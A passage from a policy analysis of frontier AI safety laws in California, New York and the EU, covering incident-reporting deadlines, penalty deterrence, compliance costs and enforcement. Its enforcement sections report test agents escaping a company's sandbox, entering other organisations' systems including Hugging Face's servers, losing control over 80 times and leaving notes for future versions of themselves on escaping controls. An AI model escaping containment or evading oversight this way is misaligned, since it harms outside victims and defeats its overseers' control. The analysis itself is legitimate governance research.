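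None of these deadlines would have started on 18 June. If they had, even California's would have expired on 3 July, eight days before agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. But a deadline that ran from the break-in would punish a developer for failing to report something it honestly didn't know about.

If the deadline starts at discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. New York reduces this problem slightly by starting the deadline when a company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it can't wait for its lawyers to reach a final conclusion. The National Law Review advises developers to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them. It is unclear how this rule applies when one team has the facts but the people responsible for reporting don't, as happened at OpenAI in May. A duty to search for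 incidents would help more than a shorter deadline. The EU's Code has a version of this duty, requiring signatories to track incidents and check outside sources such as media reports and research papers.

Even a timely report might not have reached Australia. California's law requires the company to report to the state, which may pass the report to its legislature and agencies or to the federal government. The law doesn't mention foreign governments or require the company to tell the victim. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require the company to tell the victim, but reports under the frontier safety laws go mainly to regulators.

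### Does a duty to report discourage honesty?

A company that must report its mistakes may look less hard for them. Its lawyers may tell staff to write less down, and engineers may hesitate to call something an incident if doing so could lead to a penalty. This is a serious objection to rules whose deadlines start at discovery, because the company largely controls how soon it discovers a problem.

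California's and New York's laws only partly protect companies that report incidents. Both exempt the reports from public records requests, which spares companies embarrassment and helps keep useful details from attackers. But neither law stops the state's attorney general from using a report as evidence, and New York's regulator must consider passing reports to the attorney general. Still, a large developer that hides a reportable incident risks a penalty for failing to report it.

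Under the EU's Code, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code's wording gives companies no immunity, so the AI Office could still use a report's contents to decide where to investigate.

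Companies could be more open about near misses, in which a serious incident might have happened but didn't. In May, OpenAI's team saw what looks like a near miss. Agents had reached the internet against the rules, but nobody had yet connected this with harm to anyone outside the company. If OpenAI had told a regulator then, the regulator could have asked whether the tests were safe to continue and warned other companies that used the same software. The Code requires companies to consider near misses when they review their frameworks, but sets no separate deadline for reporting them. SB 53 doesn't mention near misses.

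An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended wider "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use information a company volunteers when taking enforcement action against that company. A government review of the Medicare breach also recommended exploring protections for reports of near misses. The government accepted the review's recommendations but left such protections out of its announcement of a planned safety law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

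If these protections are too broad, a company that expects to be caught might report everything first and then argue that the government can't use any of it. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by protecting the report itself while letting prosecutors prove the same facts from other evidence.

Relying on goodwill is much harder to justify for a serious incident with an outside victim. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack. In the Medicare case, the government says it wasn't told until September. After discovering the incident, OpenAI took at least ten days, and perhaps more than a month, to report it. These cases suggest that companies are less forthcoming when nobody else knows, though two incidents at one company can't show how the whole industry behaves. Penalties for hiding serious incidents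 and protection for reporting near misses would work well together, as long as the law doesn't treat a real break-in as a near miss just because nobody was hurt.

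## How does a legal duty change what pays?

A legal duty can make testing the more profitable choice. In the earlier example of two firms about to release similar models, each firm made 2 more by skipping its test, whatever its rival did. Suppose a law now requires both firms to test, and the expected penalty for skipping is 3. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability that a court or regulator imposes it.

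| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | Firm 6, rival 6 | Firm 2, rival 5 |
| **Firm skips** | Firm 5, rival 2 | Firm 1, rival 1 |

If the rival tests, the firm makes 6 by testing and 5 by skipping. If the rival skips, the firm makes 2 by testing and 1 by skipping. Testing earns 1 more either way, so both firms test and each makes 6, up from 4 without the law. Neither pays the penalty. Any expected penalty above 2 has this effect, because without the law a firm made exactly 2 more by skipping than by testing.

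With an expected penalty of 1, skipping would still pay 1 more than testing, so both firms would skip. Each would make 3 instead of the 4 it would make with no law, and the public would still get two untested models.

Weak rules can do more damage than that in some models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game in which companies work on different stages of one AI product, and each invests in performance and safety. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety. Under the paper's assumptions about costs, a low minimum can lead to less safety than no minimum. Other minimums leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its part. The two-firm example doesn't have this effect, so the danger depends on how the companies interact.

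A penalty below 2 can still help if something else already punishes carelessness. In the earlier variation, customers deserted a firm that skipped alone and cut its payoff from 8 to 5. The firm then tested only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to test. With an expected penalty of 1 as well, and *p* as the probability that the rival tests, the comparison becomes:

- Testing: 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + 4*p*.
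- Skipping: 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which comes to 3 + *p*.

Testing now pays more whenever *p* is above one-third. The law has halved how much the firm needs to trust its rival, although the penalty alone wouldn't have changed the firm's decision.

### When the law binds only one firm

Suppose the penalty of 3 applies to the firm but not to its rival, perhaps because the rival is too small or sells its model in another country. The firm tests, because testing still earns it 1 more than skipping. The rival skips, because skipping earns it 8 and testing only 6. Compared with having no law, the firm's profit falls from 4 to 2 and the rival's rises from 4 to 8.

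When the law binds only one firm, the public gets one tested model instead of none, which is an improvement unless most customers move to the untested one. The firm bound by the law has good reason to complain. Repealing the law would raise its profit from 2 to 4, but extending the law to its rival would raise its profit to 6. A company that already tests carefully can therefore gain more from a wider law than from no law.

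A law that requires safety practices a company already follows adds little to that company's costs and removes the advantage rivals gain by skipping them. Anthropic's position fits this pattern. When it endorsed SB 53, it described the bill as formalising practices it already followed. In its share listing documents, it warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on all frontier AI companies, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported.

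A law does less to put competitors on equal terms when it misses some of them. Within a large market, it can cover foreign developers too. The EU's duties apply to any model on its market, so a Chinese developer that competes with OpenAI for customers in Germany has the same duties as OpenAI. In Brazil, EU law may still cover OpenAI's model because OpenAI also sells it in Europe, but a competitor that stays out of Europe has no EU duties. Even when a law covers a foreign company, the regulator may struggle to enforce it if the company has no assets or staff within its reach.

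Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer has duties if the model is above the thresholds, but a regulator can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Other companies can also build products on those copies without having done the original testing.

The revenue threshold can temporarily exclude a leading developer because it is based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would not have needed a safety framework at any point that year, because its 2024 revenue was below $500 million, even though it was already one of the leading developers.

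There is a reasonable case for exempting small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, argues that duties should match both the risk and the company's resources. It accepts that any threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. But companies can adapt to whatever officials measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly all the major rules assume progress comes from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first and biggest stage of training. Companies that improve their models in other ways could escape new duties, though SB 53 narrows this gap by counting later training too.

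### When is a penalty large enough?

For a company that cares only about money, the two-firm example leads to a simple rule. The company complies when its gain from a breach is smaller than the expected penalty:

*G* < *p* × *F*

*G* is the gain, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is now the probability that the company has to pay it. If a company has a 10% chance of having to pay a $100 million fine, the fine deters any breach that would gain it less than $10 million.

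To test the rule on current penalties, take a developer with these features:

- It earns $65 billion a year.
- Its new model will raise that revenue by 5%.
- The law requires a 30-day test, and skipping it puts the model on sale 30 days sooner.

The revenue figure is a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is slightly below Anthropic's own run rate of about $68 billion, based on the $16.96 billion in revenue that Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives for the third quarter of 2026. The other two figures are invented.

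The new model brings in an extra $3.25 billion a year, so 30 days of those sales are worth about $267 million. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover, so the table includes several turnover figures.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of paying it in full that would deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | None: too small even if certain |
| EU, on turnover of $4.6 billion | $138 million | None: too small even if certain |
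| EU, on turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Above 18% |
| EU, on turnover of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | Above 14% |

California's maximum fine is about eight minutes of this company's revenue. Even if the company were certain to pay it, the fine would deter only a shortcut that brought the release forward by less than three hours. A court could count each of the 30 days as a separate violation, but the $30 million total would still be about a ninth of the gain. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047 would have set penalties as a percentage of computing costs, so larger models would have carried larger penalties.

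The EU's fine looks much stronger, but its limit depends on the previous year's turnover, which weakens it for a company that is growing very fast. A company with turnover of $9 billion last year would face a maximum of $270 million, which barely matches the gain even if the fine is certain. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about half that, which gives the $138 million in the table. In competition cases, the Commission uses turnover from the year before its decision. If it did the same here and decided the case in 2027, the limit would be far higher, because Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would reach about $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter only matched the third. A slow investigation could therefore end in a larger fine.

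A 14% chance of a fine is harder to reach than it may sound, because the Commission has to notice the breach, prove it and choose to fine the company. If each step has an even chance, the overall probability is 12.5%, and the company would come out slightly ahead by skipping the test. This calculation assumes the largest possible fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, $195 million, the company would still come out ahead even if the fine were certain.

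The $267 million is only a rough measure of the company's gain, because it is revenue and serving more customers costs money. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the same share of the extra sales went on computing, the gain would fall to about $120 million. The $138 million fine would then deter the breach if the company were nearly certain to be fined.

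But customers who arrive a month early may stay for years and spend more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The company also owes large sums whether or not its next model is ready. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, or almost $6 billion a month. Together, these factors could easily make a month's head start worth more than $267 million.

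### What does compliance cost?

Obeying the law takes staff and paperwork as well as time. The best estimate for frontier models comes from The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The largest models had the lowest percentage. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the main costs were:

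| Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 |

That comes to about €1.4 million for a model that costs €2 billion. The estimate assumes the developer hires five more people for a little over five months at San Francisco salaries.

The Future Society wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to present the costs as small. It also based its figures on a European Parliament draft, before the final Act or the Code of Practice existed. The Code's requirements for security, monitoring and regular reports could cost considerably more than it estimated. But even ten times the estimated cost would be under 1% of the investment.

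Some much higher figures are for other kinds of AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and an overhead of up to 17% on development costs. These can't both apply to a frontier model. The Future Society estimates that GPT-4 took an investment of €457 million, and 17% of that would be about €78 million, nearly 200 times €400,000.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required frontier developers to report to the department every quarter. Officials estimated that this would take 15 companies 333 hours each a year, or 5,000 hours in total. Three industry groups said the estimate was far too low. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, asked three chatbots for estimates, and the highest was 1,140 hours for the first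 year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and he calls all such estimates "heroic". Still, at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000, which the company in the example earns in less than a minute.

California's transparency reports may cost the largest developers almost nothing extra. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says developers who already publish the required information in their system cards would count as complying.

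None of these estimates includes the sales a company loses while it waits. In the worked example, the 30-day delay costs well over a hundred times as much as The Future Society's estimate for evaluations and paperwork. So a company has little financial reason to avoid writing reports or paying testers, but a strong one to cut the testing short. It will be most tempted to break duties that set a minimum time for testing or let a bad result hold up a release.

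### Other things a company could lose

If a company breaks the law, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw its model as well as fine it. The company's loss depends on how much the Commission withdraws. Suppose the company in the example makes a fifth of its sales in the EU. Losing all of those sales for 30 days would cost it about $1.07 billion, four times what it gained by skipping the test. If it lost only the new model and sold its old one instead, it would lose about $53 million a month, and the order would have to last five months to cancel the gain.

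False statements can cost a company more once it has sold shares to the public. Under US securities law, investors who lose money because a company misled them can sue it. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $2 trillion costs its investors $20 billion, so an investor lawsuit could cost far more than California's penalty.

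On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors would struggle to sue successfully over those words, because US courts generally hold that no reasonable investor would rely on vague assurances. A specific claim, such as that outside evaluators tested a model for two weeks, is much easier to disprove, and the safety laws make companies publish more claims of this kind. But securities law protects investors, so it does little about a reckless release that never hurts the share price.

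A duty can also strengthen safety staff in internal arguments. Before there was a law, a safety team that wanted two more weeks before a release could only ask the chief executive to weigh its advice against the lost sales. Now, if the framework promises those two weeks, the team can say that an early release would be illegal, and the company's lawyers will probably take its side. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law also forbids directors to break the law knowingly, even when they expect the breach to be profitable. This matters a good deal for the deterrence rule, because the directors can't openly make the calculation in the last two sections.

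Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors already had some freedom to put safety first. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. But this duty doesn't specify how long to test a model. A safety team can make a stronger case by citing a specific legal duty.

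The same staff can put pressure on the company by leaving. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that employees who joined for the safety mission may leave if they think the company isn't living up to its values (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its revenue over the previous 12 months came to more than $6.6 million per employee. That average doesn't show what any one person contributes, but losing a few leading researchers would probably hurt the company more than a $1 million fine. A public finding that Anthropic broke its own framework would give those researchers a clear reason to leave.

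Finally, a company can no longer drop a promise quietly, because customers, journalists and recruits will see the change and can object. But SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and nothing in the Act prevented that. The Act also allows 30 days to publish a change, so the company in the worked example could weaken its promise, release the model at once and keep the change secret for its whole head start.

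### Rules in advance or payment after harm

A state could make developers pay for any harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it, instead of setting rules for their behavior. The economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no regulator has to work out which precautions those are. Shavell set out four considerations that determine when liability works better than rules.

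| Consideration | Liability works better when | Rules work better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies understand the risks better than the regulator | The regulator understands them better |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm they cause | The harm could exceed what they own |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find and sue whoever harmed them | Harm is hard to trace, widely spread or slow to appear |
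| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts handle few cases | Checking companies is cheap |

Frontier AI developers have more expertise than regulators, which favours liability over rules, although the EU and the US states partly get around this by having developers write their own frameworks. Administrative cost usually counts against rules, but it matters less here than in most industries because regulators have so few frontier developers to check.

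Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a strong reason to set safety rules rather than rely on liability alone. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $300 million is worth buying. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million and it won't buy the safeguard. A company worth $2 trillion could lose the full $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion and it will buy the safeguard.

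Liability therefore gives the least protection against small companies with dangerous models. The US state laws place their heavier duties only on companies with high revenue, so they also protect least against these small companies. This is a serious argument for basing a company's duties on what its model can do, whatever its revenue.

Insurance could reduce the problem if insurers covered very large losses and charged careless developers more. But *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of liabilities its insurance may not cover. If insurers won't cover the largest losses, premiums won't give developers a reason to prevent them.

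Lawsuits over AI catastrophes would also be hard to win. A cyberattack victim may never learn which model the attackers used, and the developer can blame the attackers. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers without waiting for a disaster, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. US federal courts normally require plaintiffs to show an actual or imminent injury, which makes a case about a possible future disaster difficult.

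Shavell concluded that societies often do best to use both regulation and liability, and that obeying the rules shouldn't free a company from paying for harm. If it did, no company would have a reason to do more than the rules require. California has followed this principle so far, since neither complying with SB 53 nor passing an audit under SB 813 gives a developer immunity.

### When companies treat a fine as a price

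Penalties can also weaken people's other reasons for behaving well. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), which reports a 20-week experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four charged no fine.

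Late collections at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their old level. There was no such change at the other four centres. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have decided that they were now buying a service at a low price. When the centres dropped the fine near the end of the experiment, late collections stayed at the higher level.

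California's penalty could have the same effect. Many developers tested their models before any law required it, partly because their staff thought it was right. If the fine for breaking a published promise is at most $1 million, an executive may start to see it as the price of an early release. The Haifa result also suggests that repealing the fine later wouldn't necessarily restore the sense that testing is the right thing to do.

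The comparison with day-care centres is imperfect. The centres billed parents a small amount in private and did not suggest that they had broken the law. A developer that violates SB 53 faces a public lawsuit from the attorney general, and its customers, investors and employees may care about the result. New York's penalty also triples after the first violation, unlike a price, which stays the same each time someone pays it. And a fine much larger than the gain would deter a company even if its executives saw it purely as a price.

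However, larger fines also push companies to look for ways to comply only on paper. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", a mix of avoidance and evasion in which a company follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. High compliance costs give a company a reason to avoid the substance of its duties, and heavy penalties encourage it to do so within the wording of the law.

SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its promises, so a developer that has promised two weeks of testing will do it only if breaking the promise and rewriting it would both cost more than the testing. Raising California's maximum penalty to $1 billion would make breaking the promise expensive, but removing it from the framework would cost no more than before.

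## Who checks compliance, and what has been enforced?

As of late November 2026, no authority appears to have fined a developer under the frontier safety laws of the EU or the US states. The European Commission has sent questions to companies, and California has sued OpenAI under older laws that apply to any business. How well a fine deters a company depends on whether officials can find and prove a breach.

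### What each enforcer can do

| Enforcer | Getting information | Testing the model | Forcing a change | Fining the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Commission | Can demand documents and answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to the EU's Court of Justice |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports | No | No | No |
| California's attorney general | Can issue subpoenas | No special power | Through a court | Through a court |
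| New York's DIGIT office, from January 2027 | Receives filings and can require more | Works with a university centre | Can't stop a release | State attorney general sues for the main penalties |

The AI Office has the widest powers. The AI Act gives it and the Commission a series of steps, from mild to severe:

1. The AI Office asks a company for documents and other information. The Commission can fine the company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
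2. If the answers aren't enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission requires the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission imposes a fine.

Officials don't have to take every step. For example, they could fine a company for a false answer without testing its model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation.

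In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them fund research or promote AI in industry, so only some are available to supervise frontier models. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports from developers and runs a channel for the public to report incidents. From January 2027, it will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies. The office can pass on worrying reports, but only the attorney general can sue the company. He can subpoena documents before suing, but if the company sends very little, he has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena or sue with what he has.

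New York's regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. According to The Paypers, the state has opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect. The state can take action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, funded by $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It could give New York technical expertise that California's enforcers lack, as long as companies let the centre test their models and its donors have no stake in the results.

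### Every step so far

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | Tell OpenAI to preserve evidence of the Hugging Face attack |
| Late August or early September | European Commission | Asks more than 30 companies for information |
| September or October | California's attorney general | Subpoenas OpenAI |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirms an investigation of the AI industry |
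| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sues OpenAI |
| November | European Commission | Sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions |

Nearly all of these steps followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Officials have mostly reacted to incidents that became public, and there is little sign that any have routinely checked whether developers follow their own frameworks.

The European Commission wrote to the 30 companies within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Its November questions were more specific. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

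These questions are only the first stage of enforcement. Three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines. One of the three, The Future Society, has long wanted stricter rules. The Commission had held its powers for less than four months and needs facts before it can defend a fine in court, so the slow start isn't yet evidence of weak enforcement.

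In the US, the 15 attorneys general acted fastest. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the group. The group demanded in a letter that OpenAI keep everything related to the attack, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping the company's controls, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Such a letter makes destroying evidence much riskier, though it doesn't accuse the company of breaking a law.

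Iowa and Pennsylvania, which both joined the group, have no frontier safety law. Such states have to rely on general consumer law and may have few specialists. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although the company had only been testing it.

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can fine one that later breaks a settlement.

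Congress has had less success. Its members have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. He had said on 30 September that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates his subpoena to September, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. On either date, he sued less than three months after the subpoena.

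The state argues that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. It also argues that the testing was a public nuisance because it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, the court would weigh the risk to outsiders against the social value of the tests.

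The argument that OpenAI was reckless rests on what it knew beforehand. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, deliberately removed their protections for testing, and then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline supports part of this, since it shows that one of the company's teams saw forbidden internet access in May.

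The state and OpenAI differ on how the company learned that it had lost control. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published timeline, OpenAI says a security alert led it to its own agents on 19–20 July. If that is right, OpenAI's monitoring did eventually work, but more than a week after the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

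California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK notes that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent reaching a website that should have been blocked. Without the details, nobody outside the case can tell how serious the incidents were.

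Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding those details. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, a little public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Companies often resist broad subpoenas and negotiate over what they must produce, so thin answers don't prove that OpenAI was hiding something. Even so, the case shows that an official with subpoena power can spend weeks asking a company what happened and still not find out.

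### What California could win

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The company in the earlier worked example, with revenue of $65 billion a year, takes in that much in a little over three minutes.

A court could count violations very differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and a similar law on false advertising. It counted about 240,000 misleading communications, such as brochures for patients, at $1,250 each. If a judge found that OpenAI's safety claims misled the public and counted violations by the number of people reached, the penalty could be large. But the state would have to prove that the claims were misleading,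 and it may be hard to establish how many people read a blog post about internal testing.

California is also asking the court to take away the profits OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct. These could far exceed the penalties, but they would be hard to calculate because OpenAI never intended to sell the main model involved in the attack.

A court order to change OpenAI's practices would probably do more for safety than any payment. A judge could require stronger isolation and monitoring for tests and hold the company in contempt if it didn't comply. The order would create a binding containment standard for OpenAI, which SB 53 doesn't set. But it would cover only OpenAI, and a judge with no background in AI would have to decide what counts as adequate isolation.

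The California Attorney General's Office also uses the externality argument for intervening in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

### OpenAI's reply, and a wider suit

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

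He has a point about rivals, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its controls. If the problem is shared, that also supports imposing duties on every developer. OpenAI had already asked California for more regulation in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

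Four advocacy groups brought a broader case on 12 November, four days before Bonta's, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

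The groups filed in state court, so the federal rules on who can sue don't apply. But since 2004 California has let private parties sue under this law only if the unfair practice cost them money or property. Advocacy groups may find that difficult to show, but Bonta doesn't have to show it.

### Why the state turned to older laws

The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the state can base an "unlawful" practice claim under the Unfair Competition Law on the breach of another law, in principle including SB 53. But news reports on the suit describe only the two older laws, and the $2,500 penalty comes from the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so Bonta had a strong reason to use it if he thought he could win.

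His choice is understandable given the limits of SB 53. Shortly after the attack, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report it, and the tests may not have clearly broken any promise in the company's framework.

I think the case only partly supports an argument that opponents of new AI laws could make, that old laws are enough. The Unfair Competition Law is broad enough to cover a badly run test, but Bonta used it four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. The law also doesn't specify how to contain a model, so it gives developers much less guidance in advance than a rule requiring isolated test environments would.

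SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from January 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that those audits and the bill's other duties could have helped prevent incidents like these. An auditor might well have asked why two teams at OpenAI weren't sharing what they knew, but would have been less likely to find the unknown software flaw that the agents used.

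### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without meeting those commitments.

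OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that its framework required the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and said it didn't believe this model could. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

This case would test SB 53 much more directly than the Hugging Face attack does, because the state would only have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework. But the dispute is about how to read that framework, which OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. Only Bonta can seek penalties under the Act, and he doesn't appear to have taken any public action on the complaint.

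The complaint does show that publishing frameworks has some value. Because OpenAI had published both its promises and its account of the new model, a small group could compare them and point to a possible gap within days of the release.

### What officials can check for themselves

Regulators get much of what they know about a developer from the developer itself. For five typical claims, the table shows what evidence outsiders can see and what they would need to confirm each one.

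| A company's claim | What outsiders can see | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "We published our framework before the deadline" | The document and its date | Nothing more |
| "We trained this model with fewer than 10^26 operations" | Rough estimates based on its chips and performance | Computing records |
| "Outside testers had two weeks" | The testers' names, if published | Access logs and the testers' own account |
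| "The model gave little help with weapons" | A reported score | Test records, or a new test with the safeguards off |
| "We lost control of our agents 80 times" | Traces on victims' systems | The company's activity logs |

The open letter to EU leaders asked the EU to build the capacity to verify this kind of claim, especially about computing power and test results. The AI Office already has the legal power to do some of this checking. For example, it could rerun a weapons test on a model and compare the scores with the company's. A new test would be much less useful for finding out whether agents escaped six months ago, because the evidence is in old logs that the company may not have kept.

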